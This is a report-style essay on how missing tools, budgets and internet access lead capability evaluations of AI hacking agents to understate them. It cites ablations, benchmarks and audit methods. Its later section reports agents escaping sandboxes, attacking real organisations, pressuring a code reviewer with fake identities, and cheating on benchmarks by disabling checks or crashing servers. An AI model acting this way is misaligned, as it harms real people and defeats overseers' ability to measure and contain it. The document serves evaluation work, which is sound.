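Bad advice can't explain all of the changes, because the agents seldom asked for any. Agents in the harness that went from 83 to 90 had consulted its knowledge base in half of their runs, and those in the harness that went from 42 to 57 had done so in nine of 44. The harness that fell from 88 to 84 instead applied its stored knowledge to every page automatically, which reliably helped with one exercise based on a published flaw.

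Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the tools. In one harness, replacing DeepSeek-v3.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the score from 77 to 99, and replacing it with GPT-5.2 lowered it to 55. GPT-5.2 scored low partly because the harness treated any turn without a tool call as the end of the job, which sometimes ended its runs after about 20 of the 100 allowed turns.

The same harness let the model hand part of a job to a second agent. DeepSeek-v3.2 never did so, but Claude Opus 4.6 did on a few of the harder exercises and solved one that way. An ablation with only DeepSeek-v3.2 would have shown no benefit from the second agent, which could lead to the kind of mistake that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes.

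### Failures that tools can fix

Experiments on tools are easier to interpret if one knows why the agents were failing. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, examined 200 failed runs by five earlier hacking agents. In 42% of them, the agent described a sound approach but couldn't carry it out, for example because it lacked a program or got a command wrong. The researchers class these as failures that better tools can fix. In the other 58%, which they class as failures of planning and memory, the agent had used its tools successfully but then made other mistakes, such as forgetting a password it had found earlier or sticking with one idea when an easier route was open.

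The share of failures that better tools would fix depended on the length of the task. By the researchers' count, it was 68% on web exercises that typically took one to three steps and 21% on a simulated company network, where an attack took five to ten steps. As a check, the researchers gave one agent the missing documentation and instructions for its tools, and its success rate on the web exercises rose from 27% to 38%.

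They then built an agent of their own and added its parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode.

| Setup | 104 web exercises | 13 single machines | Network of 5 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With planning software as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer gives the agent 38 security tools with a fixed format for requests and results, ready-made sequences of actions, and searchable documentation. It added 14 percentage points on the web exercises. Because the agent already had a command line, much of that gain may come from tools that are easier to use rather than from new functions.

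On the network, adding the tool layer did not improve the agent's performance. Deng and colleagues take this as evidence that planning was the obstacle. But they added the tool layer before the planning software and the memory, and an agent that doesn't retain the passwords it finds can't do much with better tools. The layer might have helped more once those were in place, and removing it from the finished agent would have tested this.

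An evaluator can use the distinction between planning failures and missing programs to decide what to repair, but not to decide which failures are reassuring. The planning software and the memory are also programs outside the model. An attacker could build them, and they doubled the number of machines the agent took over on the network. A planning failure in a bare harness is therefore weak evidence of inability, just as a failure caused by a missing program is.

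The figures also need some caution because the researchers were testing their own system. Results on the web exercises varied by 2–3 points between trials and results on the single machines by about one, so the gain from 8 machines to 9 could be chance. They tested only one network and ran three trials of each condition. A full attempt on the network cost about $28.50, so the reference attacker's $9,000 for AI services would pay for more than 300 attempts.

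Several harnesses can produce similar scores that are all far below what the model can do, so a narrow spread can misleadingly suggest that the harness no longer matters much. Five older agents scored 27–39% on the web exercises with GPT-4o and 40–49% with GPT-5. With GPT-5.2, the four older agents in the comparison scored 50–61%, while the researchers' new agent reached 85%.

In an earlier experiment, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, AI models with a purpose-built toolkit fully took over 5 of 10 test networks, each with 25 to 50 machines, and partly took over 4 more. Without the toolkit, they failed almost completely. *Incalmo* (2025), the paper behind the toolkit, explains that the model decides in broad terms what to do and expert-written components carry it out. The toolkit therefore handled many of the details that agents lose track of, whereas Deng and colleagues' tool layer left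 the agent to manage the whole attack. Some of the toolkit was made with the test scenarios in mind, so an attacker with public software might not do as well.

A better model can also make such a toolkit less necessary. In a later comparison by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave up during the first stage of an attack when it had only standard tools. When it had the toolkit, the toolkit did the work of that stage for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got through that stage with standard tools.

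### Choosing a tool and using it correctly

An agent that has the right program on its machine can still choose another one or write the command incorrectly. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) measured program choice and command writing separately, using 5,000 requests that covered 1,642 security programs. Each request described a job in ordinary language, and the model had to write a single command to do it. Models worked under three conditions: without help, with a shortlist of 20 programs that included the right one, and with the shortlist plus official documentation. The table gives averages over 24 configurations of open-weight models. Its last column shows exact commands as a share of correct program choices.

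| Help | Right program | Exact command | Exact command, given the right program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 22.3% | 31% |
| Shortlist | 95.2% | 28.3% | 30% |
| Shortlist and documentation | 94.6% | 73.1% | 77% |

The shortlist almost eliminated wrong choices, but it did not help the models use the program they had chosen. Documentation did help them use it, so an evaluator who installs a program without its manual may not have given the model the function that program provides. Manuals for public software are usually free, so the reference attacker would have them.

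The effect is probably smaller in a full agent run. The models in *KaliBench* had one try and saw no result, whereas an agent can read an error message, look up the program's built-in help and try again. The scoring also accepts only the expected program, so a model without a shortlist gets no credit for choosing another program that would do the job equally well.

Three stronger systems attempted the requests without help. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 62% of the commands exactly, Codex running GPT-5.5 wrote 52%, and Claude Opus 5 wrote 44%. Claude Opus 5 left more than a quarter of the requests unanswered, probably because of safety restrictions, and got 60% of its answers right. Li and colleagues did not test these systems with documentation, so how much it would improve their scores is unknown.

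The researchers also trained a small open model on similar requests, training that the reference attacker could do on rented processors. This raised the model's rate of exact commands without help from 20% to 32%. Giving the untrained model a shortlist and documentation raised the rate to 67%.

Agents can also leave memory unused. One harness in Peng and colleagues' experiment had a notebook where the agent could record its findings. The agent wrote in it often but read it in only two runs, once just to sum up at the end and once before returning, because of the notes, to an idea that didn't work. A checklist would have counted this agent as having memory, although in practice it had almost none.

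### Memory, budget and earlier attempts at elicitation

Memory works better when the harness supplies it automatically than when the model has to request it. Another of the 13 harnesses put the agent's notes into the model's input at every turn, which helped the agent complete an exercise that required exploiting several flaws in sequence. Compaction, in which the harness automatically condenses earlier work, similarly helped GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's simulated networks. OpenAI shows the gain in a chart but doesn't state its size in the text.

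Summarising an agent's record too early can do harm. Peng and colleagues tested a harness that summarised the record whenever it passed 6,400 tokens, and the agent lost clues it had not yet followed up. The harness's low score of 48 can't be attributed to memory alone, because it also had three planners that sometimes gave conflicting advice.

A shortage of tokens can hide as much of an agent's ability as a poor tool set. AISI's tenfold increase in the token budget, which OpenAI cites, improved performance by up to 59%, while Deng and colleagues' tool layer brought a relative gain of 26% on the web exercises. The tasks and models differ, and 59% is the largest gain AISI saw, so this doesn't prove that evaluators should increase the token budget before improving the tools. Wei and colleagues' inexpensive improvements, which included more attempts and more steps, also suggest that the budget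 matters.

Better tools can also reduce the number of model calls an agent needs. Deng and colleagues' full agent needed a median of 12 calls per web exercise, compared with an average of 15.6 for the older agents, and it succeeded more often.

In March 2024, METR published a study of how much further an outsider could improve GPT-4 as an agent, using 195 tasks, most of them programming, reasoning or question answering. An early version of the model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks. A version that OpenAI had trained further completed 30% with the same basic tools. METR then added tools for editing files, browsing and reading images, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant, so evaluators at the time had reason to expect little from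 such additions.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well as an agent. METR noted that its final figure combined the effects of the tools and the second model, that it had only restricted access for further training, and that the tasks were not chosen to resemble dangerous ones. Only two tasks came from cybersecurity. Two public agents of the time did worse than METR's simplest agent with the same model, so a poorly designed harness could already lower a model's performance.

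In the same study, METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas AISI's were still improving at 100 million. The tasks are different, but evaluators can't assume that a token budget that was generous in 2024 is still enough.

METR has had similar results with newer models. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no sign that either coding agent outperformed METR's own simple harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. All of these harnesses let the agent act and see the results, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse the models would do without a necessary tool.

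### When a tool decides the result

Research in other fields shows how large that loss can be. *AutoformBench* (2026) tests agents on writing mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 of 230 problems when it had tools and could revise its work, but only 6 when it had to answer in one attempt without tools or feedback from the checker. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 148 to 3. The experiment removed the tools, the feedback and the chance to revise together, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

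*SimuVerity* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on building computer models of engineering systems. Its results became much worse when it lost only the ability to run simulations and kept the tools for building and inspecting models. They also became much worse when it lost all the special tools, with lower scores on 8 of the 10 tasks. The researchers ran each task three times. They had picked tasks on which the agent did well with all its tools, so the experiment probably exaggerates the loss.

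In other experiments, tools made little difference. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied two agents that could use tools to examine images. Of the problems the agents solved with tools, 93% for one agent and 96% for the other could also be solved in at least one setup without them. When Lin and colleagues stopped coding agents from running the code, the agents still fixed nearly as many bugs.

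A plausible explanation is that a tool matters most when it lets the agent do or check something it otherwise couldn't. Without running its engineering models, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't tell whether they worked, but a coding agent can often see a bug by reading the code. The comparison of 115 tools with 30 also fits this explanation, because the smaller set still let the agent write programs. So the number of tools is a poor guide to completeness, and a single missing function can ruin a test even when the agent has many other tools.

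Whether a tool appears to help can depend on how success is measured. *AlphaDiana* (2026) removed the tool descriptions from two harnesses and tested them on science questions and competition mathematics. Accuracy fell in three of four comparisons with one harness and rose in three of four with the other. In one of the mathematics tests, the model Kimi got 116 of 120 attempts right without the tools and 104 with them. But it solved all 30 problems at least once in four attempts with the tools, while without them it failed one problem all four times. An attacker who can try repeatedly would therefore prefer the setup with tools, despite its lower average accuracy.

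### Tests on the strongest models of late 2026

Few experiments of this kind have included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, and none of the hacking ablations did. The comparison of 115 tools with 30 used DeepSeek-v3.2 on 22 exercises, and Deng and colleagues ran their tool layer on GPT-5.2. The newest models in *KaliBench* are GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which had no documentation.

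Even for the strongest models, the choice of harness can affect results on robot control and other physical tasks. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) ran these models on 456 tests in different harnesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 34% in Codex and 22% in Claude Code, a gap too wide to be chance with that many tests. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26% and 25%, so an evaluator who tested only that model would have concluded that the harness hardly mattered.

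*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared three ways for GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated robot in 200 tasks. The model could get camera images in all three. It succeeded in 83% of the tasks when it moved the robot through separate tool calls and got camera images after every move, but in only 68.5% when it had to remember to ask for the images. When it could write short programs to control the robot, it succeeded in 94%, and each success took about a third as many model calls.

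An average score can hide gains on some tasks and losses on others. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), giving the model a helper agent for planning raised its average score on 42 robot tasks from 22.8 to 26.0. Its score on tasks that needed memory rose from 22 to 41, but its score on the open-ended category fell from 32 to 19. A helper agent for carrying out the plan left the average slightly lower, at 21.6.

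Small changes like these are hard to distinguish from chance. *ACED-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents gather and use evidence about causes, repeated its runs with nothing changed. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 50% to 59% on the second run and returned to 50% on the third. Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 39% to 35%, then returned to 39%. An evaluator who had added a tool between the first and second runs might have attributed Astra's 9-point gain to the tool.

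## Tools that an agent downloads or writes itself

Many of the agents in these experiments had a command line, so in principle they could have downloaded or written any other tools they needed. Evaluators might therefore supply a command line and let the agent assemble the rest of its tool set. If this always worked, any tool set with a command line would be complete, and evaluators would not need a checklist.

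An agent can download or write a missing tool only if the software is reachable from the sandbox or simple enough to write from scratch. The agent must also recognise what it lacks, install or build the tool correctly, and have enough budget for both that work and the task itself.

### Agents that built what they lacked

The best evidence for the shortcut comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as the institute's hardest test of this kind so far. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. AISI disabled internet access for every run, so the agents could not download anything.

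In AISI's hardened cyber range, the agents started on a machine with standard security programs. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that they also "built or repaired their own tools", which no model had done in AISI's earlier simulated networks. AISI takes this as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving. The network may also be part of the reason, because ready-made programs are less likely to be enough on a network with no planted weaknesses.

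GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that its true success rate on this network is above 75%. A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended by giving the models extra access to internal systems at the start, and no human defenders were watching. Even so, a missing program was not a serious obstacle for these two models.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its failures don't show whether it lacked the skill for the attack or only a tool it couldn't make. AISI notes that a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve on its results.

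The main weakness of the shortcut is that a model that fails a hard technical task may well be bad at making tools for it too. Models that can build their own tools will tend to pass the test, and inability claims are about models that fail. An attacker could give a failing model a finished program that it would never have produced alone.

### Where the four premises fail

An agent can write some missing tools by programming alone, but not those that need data, trained weights or an account with another company. A date converter for the parish registers consists only of rules, so an agent with no internet access could write one. A handwriting reader also needs a trained model, and the agent would need thousands of transcribed pages and a graphics processor to train one.

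Rebuilding an existing tool falls between these two cases. In October 2026 AISI published a test of whether leading coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. This matters for managed access, in which a tool's makers decide who may use it. If an agent can rebuild a tool from its published description, an attacker whom the makers turned away might still get it. The tools an agent can reach would then include some that nobody offers to the public.

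An agent that is able to download or write a missing tool may still fail to notice that it needs one. Peng and colleagues' agent with 115 tools overlooked a suitable program that was already installed. An agent is even less likely to look for a program that was absent from its model's training data, for instance because the program came out after training ended. An agent can also use a poor substitute, as the one with 30 tools may have done when it wrote Python programs instead of using specialist software.

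A tool that an agent writes may contain mistakes that the agent can't see. In England the legal year began on 25 March until 1752, so a clerk who wrote "February 1720" meant the month that we call February 1721. A date converter that ignores this will put every entry from January to late March in the wrong year without giving an error message. Genealogists have had decades to find such problems in the programs they share, but an agent may have only an hour to check its own. In the AWS case, the attacker's AI-written programs also failed in unusual situations.

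Building tools also uses up an agent's budget. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. These figures cover the whole attack, not just the toolmaking, but they show how large a budget an agent may need if it has to work things out for itself. A limit of 10 million tokens would have stopped at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, and a limit of 24 hours would have stopped at least half of GPT-6 Astra's. The reference attacker's $9,000 for AI services would pay for about 53 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra or 20 with GPT-6 Astra at these costs.

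An attacker also has to build a tool only once. Suppose an agent needs 40 million tokens to build a tool and another 30 million to do the task with it. With 3 billion tokens, the attacker can make 98 attempts if the agent keeps the tool, but only 42 if it has to rebuild the tool each time. Many evaluations wipe the sandbox after every run, which forces the agent to rebuild. If they also limit each run to 50 million tokens, the agent will never finish. An evaluator can avoid this by giving the agent a preparation run and carrying over the programs it makes.

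Modest failure rates at each stage can add up to a large shortfall. Suppose a public handwriting reader is available for download. The agent realises that it needs one in 70% of runs, gets it working in 60% of those, and has enough budget left in 80% of the runs that remain. It then has a working reader in:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 34% of runs

The agent completes the registers in 33% of runs with a reader and 4% without one, so its overall success rate is about 14%. An attacker who installed the reader beforehand would reach 33%. The shortfall is therefore 19 percentage points, even though the agent had a command line and could download the reader. Such losses seem to occur in practice, since Deng and colleagues' tool layer helped an agent that already had a command line.

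### How internet access can spoil a test

Internet access makes the first premise much easier to satisfy. The agent can download free software, read the manual and look up facts that are newer than its training data, but it can also look up the answer to the evaluation task.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) illustrates the problem using a test of whether a model can discover weaknesses in software. The model receives a program with a flaw and has to exploit it to obtain a hidden piece of text. The model may remember the flaw from its training data or, if it has internet access, find a description online. In either case, the test measures whether the model can exploit a known flaw rather than discover a new one. But turning off internet access makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have it.

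The evaluator can resolve part of this dilemma by stating the claim precisely. If the claim is about exploiting published flaws, the agent should be able to look them up, because that is part of the job. To support a claim about discovering new flaws, the evaluator can write new tasks whose answers nobody has published. Zero Energy had no planted route, so there was no official solution to find. However, new tasks take a lot of work to make, and they don't stop an agent from attacking real systems.

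The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, has measured how often models cheat, using an AI tool it built to search the records of its past evaluations. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how evaluators built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid.

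| Benchmark | What models did | Logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CAISI's internal CVE-Bench (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

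Only the 0.3% and 0.1% rates involve looking things up. The highest rate by far was for crashing the server, which the grader accepted as a success and which required no internet access. An evaluator has to fix the grader to prevent that. All the figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. They are also little evidence of how widespread the problem is across tests. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

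Undetected cheating raises a score, while missing tools lower it. A model with a true success rate of 5% might score 10% because it cheated, or 1% because it lacked a tool. If both happen at once, the score may look reasonable even though some successes came from cheating and some failures from missing tools.

Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes in the tasks and state clear rules in the prompts. They also want each benchmark to have standard expectations about what an agent may use. This would make models easier to compare, but the standard could still allow an agent less than an attacker could use.

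If cheating were the only risk, an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities should usually leave the internet on. A reviewer can find a false success in the transcript and remove it from the results, but can't tell what the agent would have done with a program it never had. However, an agent with internet access could also attack a real organisation, and nobody can undo that afterwards.

### When agents under test attacked real systems

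In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected them to stay in the sandbox. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR said the attack's main purpose seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which looks like an attempt to game the test.

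On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to the Anadolu Agency. In a later assessment, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did unusually badly on tests of the behaviours involved, such as recklessness and willingness to probe boundaries. It looked in the model's training but could not identify a single cause.

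AISI's incident, also in July, is the clearest evidence about the risks of open access because AISI had granted that access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents were meant to download tools for their task from the internet. AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

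| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages are not reliable estimates of how often each model would do this again, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs were also not fully independent, since one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. Besides being a safety problem, this sharing means that the 122 runs provide less evidence than 122 independent ones would, and that a late success may be partly due to an earlier agent's work.

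AISI identifies several causes that other evaluators can check for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to keep away from real people. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July through its general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran.

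Every prompt should include an instruction to leave real systems alone, since adding one takes almost no effort. But Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions, giving it credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. These precautions still work if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

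By 1 October AISI had begun monitoring evaluations as they run and had reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Its testers must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. The institute also searched old transcripts containing nearly four million messages for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

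The three cases don't show that evaluators should disconnect everything. OpenAI's agents were in a sandbox meant to contain them, so a closed environment only helps if it stays closed. The Zero Energy runs revealed a dangerous capability even though they took place offline.

### Four substitutes for the open internet

Developers have started to replace the live internet with copies. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has built what it calls an offline world, a saved version of the web in which models can browse, search and use applications. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic has also disabled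 live web access for its internal evaluations.

Some evaluations are exceptions, probably including dangerous-capability tests, which are supposed to match what an attacker has. An evaluator can combine four substitutes, but each leaves something out.

| Substitute | What it restores | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy of software repositories | Most free programs, and the components that an agent's own programs need | Paid software, later releases, files stored elsewhere |
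| Saved web pages | Manuals, published facts, practice at browsing | Pages nobody saved, anything that needs a live reply |
| Simulated services | Logins, messages, practice targets | The variety of real services, the reactions of real people |
| Reviewed requests for tools | Programs that the agent asks for and a reviewer approves | Programs it doesn't think to ask for, quick trial and error |

A local copy of software repositories is the most helpful way to let an agent get its own tools, because the agent can install public programs without contacting anyone outside the sandbox. But it can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. For example, a handwriting program may install correctly and then try to download its trained model from another site, which the sandbox blocks. The transcript would show that the agent had the program and couldn't make it work. Evaluators should therefore try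 out the important programs inside the closed sandbox before the test and keep the local copy up to date.

The copy may contain answers too. Some models in CAISI's records cheated by installing a newer version of the code they were supposed to repair. The evaluator can leave out later versions of that project and keep everything else.

Saved web pages offer the same kind of control. A test of whether an agent can exploit a published flaw could include the public description of the flaw but exclude step-by-step solutions to the exercise. Evaluators can't edit the live internet this way, so a saved copy is better for some tests. But somebody has to choose the pages, and an evaluator who hasn't thought of a tool probably won't save its manual either. A large general collection reduces this risk more than a small one made for the task.

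Simulated services let an agent log in, send messages and receive replies without reaching anyone outside. They can also show how an agent would behave with real access. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are useful evidence against giving Astra open access, and obtaining them required no real attacks.

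However, a simulation may not convince the agent. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox earlier in the year, the agent named the institute and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite measures to prevent this. An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from one working for an attacker. It is more dangerous for an agent to mistake real events for a simulation. AISI still can't say for certain when the agents in its July incident understood that they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed that the whole thing was fictional.

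Reviewed requests can fill gaps that the evaluator didn't foresee. The agent asks for a program, and a person checks it and places it in the sandbox, so the agent never gets a connection of its own. The log of requests is also useful to auditors. But the method relies on the agent to recognise what it lacks, so it doesn't address the second premise. It is also slow, since five requests that each wait two hours would add ten hours to GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours. The evaluator should stop the clock during these waits because an attacker would not have them. When a reviewer refuses a request for safety reasons, the report should treat that program as a known gap if the attacker could have obtained it.

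For most tests, a copy of the software repositories and a broad collection of saved pages are a sensible starting point. Simulated services are worth building when the task involves accounts or communication, and reviewed requests can cover what is left. Even all four together can't reproduce a live commercial service or the way a stranger responds to a message. If an attack depends on one of these, the agent's failure in the sandbox doesn't show that it is unable to carry out that attack.

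Keeping the sandbox closed is also hard. OpenAI kept some connections for purposes such as logging and authentication, and when it had its own agents look for weaknesses, they found some in "almost every one of these services", Business Standard reports. The search used hundreds of billions of tokens, according to TechCentral.ie. At Kimi K2.5's price, even 200 billion tokens would cost $600,000. A small evaluator can't check its sandbox that thoroughly, so it may have to leave out the riskiest tools and report the score as a lower bound.

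## How to check that nothing important is missing

Evaluators can report a missing tool only if they know it is missing. They know this when they leave a tool out for safety reasons, but they have to look for gaps they didn't intend. No single check will find every gap, but an audit that combines several can correct some of the mistakes each one makes.

In this version of the parish register example, a searchable table of the registers would be dangerous. An evaluator gives an agent a command line, an image viewer, a database program, a file for notes and a saved collection of reference pages. The agent succeeds in 4 of 100 runs. The evaluator wants to claim that the model cannot make the table for the reference attacker, who has $18,000 and thirty days. The evaluator has set a tolerance of 5 percentage points, and uses the audit to find out whether better tools would raise the success rate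 by more than that.

### Steps and functions

The auditor breaks the threat into steps and lists the functions that each step needs, using the general checklist of eight functions as a prompt. Each function then gets a mark. "Present" means that the agent has a working tool for it, "replaceable" means that another tool or the model itself could do the job, and "absent" means that nothing could. The full table for the registers has 21 functions, including these nine:

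| Step | Function | What the agent has | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the scans | View a page | Image viewer | Present |
| Sort the scans | Straighten a crooked page | Command line, to write a program | Replaceable |
| Read the handwriting | Turn old handwriting into text | The model's own view of the scan | Replaceable |
| Read the handwriting | Look up Latin abbreviations | Saved reference pages | Present |
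| Convert the dates | Apply the old calendar rules | Command line, to write a program | Replaceable |
| Match the names | Compare variant spellings | Command line, to write a program | Replaceable |
| Build the table | Store and search records | Database program | Present |
| Every step | Record which pages are finished | File for notes | Present |
| Every step | Ask a person about an unclear entry | Nothing | Absent |

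A "replaceable" mark is a guess until somebody tests it, so the auditor gives the agent a small job for each function. The model easily reads a neat page from 1880, so the handwriting function stays marked as replaceable. But most of the registers are a century older and much harder to read, so the mark is wrong even though the model passed the test.

The table also covers only the route the auditor had in mind. If somebody has already published a printed transcription of the registers, an attacker could scan that instead of reading the handwriting. That route needs its own rows. Similarly, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) reports that a model's performance could vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area was weak evidence of its ability in the others.

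### Lists from independent experts

To find functions that the auditor overlooked, two teams of experts work separately, and each writes its own list. They see the task and the attacker profile but not the evaluator's table, because people who see a plausible list tend to add a few items and approve the rest.

Suppose Team A lists 24 functions and Team B lists 20, with 16 in common. Together they list 24 + 20 − 16 = 28 functions, including all 21 of the evaluator's and seven that the evaluator missed. One of these seven is finding a second copy of a register. English parishes used to send yearly copies to their bishop, so an entry that is illegible in the original may be clear in the copy.

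The overlap also gives an estimate of how many functions both teams missed. Biologists count animals in a similar way, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many of a later catch already carry a mark. Here, Team A found 16 of the 20 functions on Team B's list, or 80%. If it found 80% of all the functions there are, its 24 imply a total of 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30. Chapman's formula, a version of this capture-recapture method that corrects for small numbers, gives almost the same answer:

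(24 + 1) × (20 + 1) ÷ (16 + 1) − 1 = (25 × 21) ÷ 17 − 1 ≈ 30

The teams have probably missed about two functions. They have found 28, and an approximate 95% interval for the total runs from 28 to about 33, so they could have missed anywhere from none to about five.

Small decisions about wording can change the estimate. If two of the 16 matches turn out to be different functions with similar names, the teams have found 30 functions, and the estimate rises to 34. The auditor should therefore decide what counts as a match before calculating.

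The formula assumes that a function found by one team is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the other team. This assumption fails when the teams have similar training. Suppose there are 40 functions, of which 30 are familiar to anyone with that training and 10 are familiar to neither team. If the teams independently find 24 and 20 of the familiar ones, they can expect to have 24 × 20 ÷ 30 = 16 in common. Those are the numbers above, so the estimate is still 30, which includes only functions that such teams could have thought of and misses the ten unfamiliar ones.

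The search works better when the teams come from different fields. If Team A consists of archivists and Team B of programmers, their lists might share only 8 functions. They would then have found 36 between them, and the formula would give an estimate of about 57 in total. That is probably too high, because each team concentrated on a different part of the job, but an overestimate at least encourages people to keep looking.

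The method has a longer history in software inspection, where several people look for faults in a program or document. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its introduction there to 1992. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared estimates with data from real inspections and found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Two teams can therefore show that functions are missing, but not that the search is complete.

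With four or more people, *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* recommends a method called the jackknife, which allows for some faults being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it looks at how many items only one person found. If four experts find 28 functions between them, and 8 of those appear on only one list, the estimate is:

28 + 8 × (3 ÷ 4) = 34

Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer confidence intervals to single estimates because intervals carry more information. All this work concerned faults in software documents, so its results are a reason for caution but don't show how accurate the method is for lists of AI agents' tools.

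Experts can also forget what they do in practice, so the auditor should watch people do the task. These testers should have the attacker's level of skill and be free to use anything the attacker could get. The auditor should record each program they use, each web page they visit and each question they ask a colleague. Inspect, AISI's public testing software, has a mode that lets a person attempt an agent's task. According to AISI's *Human Agent*, the task should be solvable with the tools in the test environment, though the person may also use a web browser outside it. For an audit, testers also need permission to install other programs. If they repeatedly use a browser and the agent doesn't have one, the auditor should check whether the agent is missing a function it needs.

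Watching people work is a poor way to find tools that only an agent needs, because people don't use tools for things they can do unaided. An archivist who can read eighteenth-century handwriting may never mention a program that reads it, and someone who remembers where they stopped yesterday won't ask for a file of notes.

### Failures in the transcripts

Transcripts show what happened when the agent tried to use its tools. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Docent, their system for analysing agents' transcripts, on the InterCode benchmark and found software packages that the agent had tried to use but didn't have. Adding them raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made public version of the benchmark's hacking exercises, includes extra packages that people commonly use to solve them.

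After finding a failure, the auditor must decide whether to fix it or count it against the model. METR's 2024 guidelines for drawing out a model's abilities divide failures into three kinds.

| Failure | Meaning | Example from the registers | What METR advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Easy to fix, and the fix would help on almost any task | The prompt gives the wrong format for using the image viewer | Fix it even if it first appears in the final test |
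| Real | No obvious fix | The agent misunderstands how two families are related | Try to fix it on development tasks, but count it in the final test |
| Trade-off | Easy to fix for one task, but the fix may do harm on others | The agent enlarges every word, which helps on faint pages and wastes its budget on clear ones | Either fix it in the final test too, or work on the main cases in development and count the rest |

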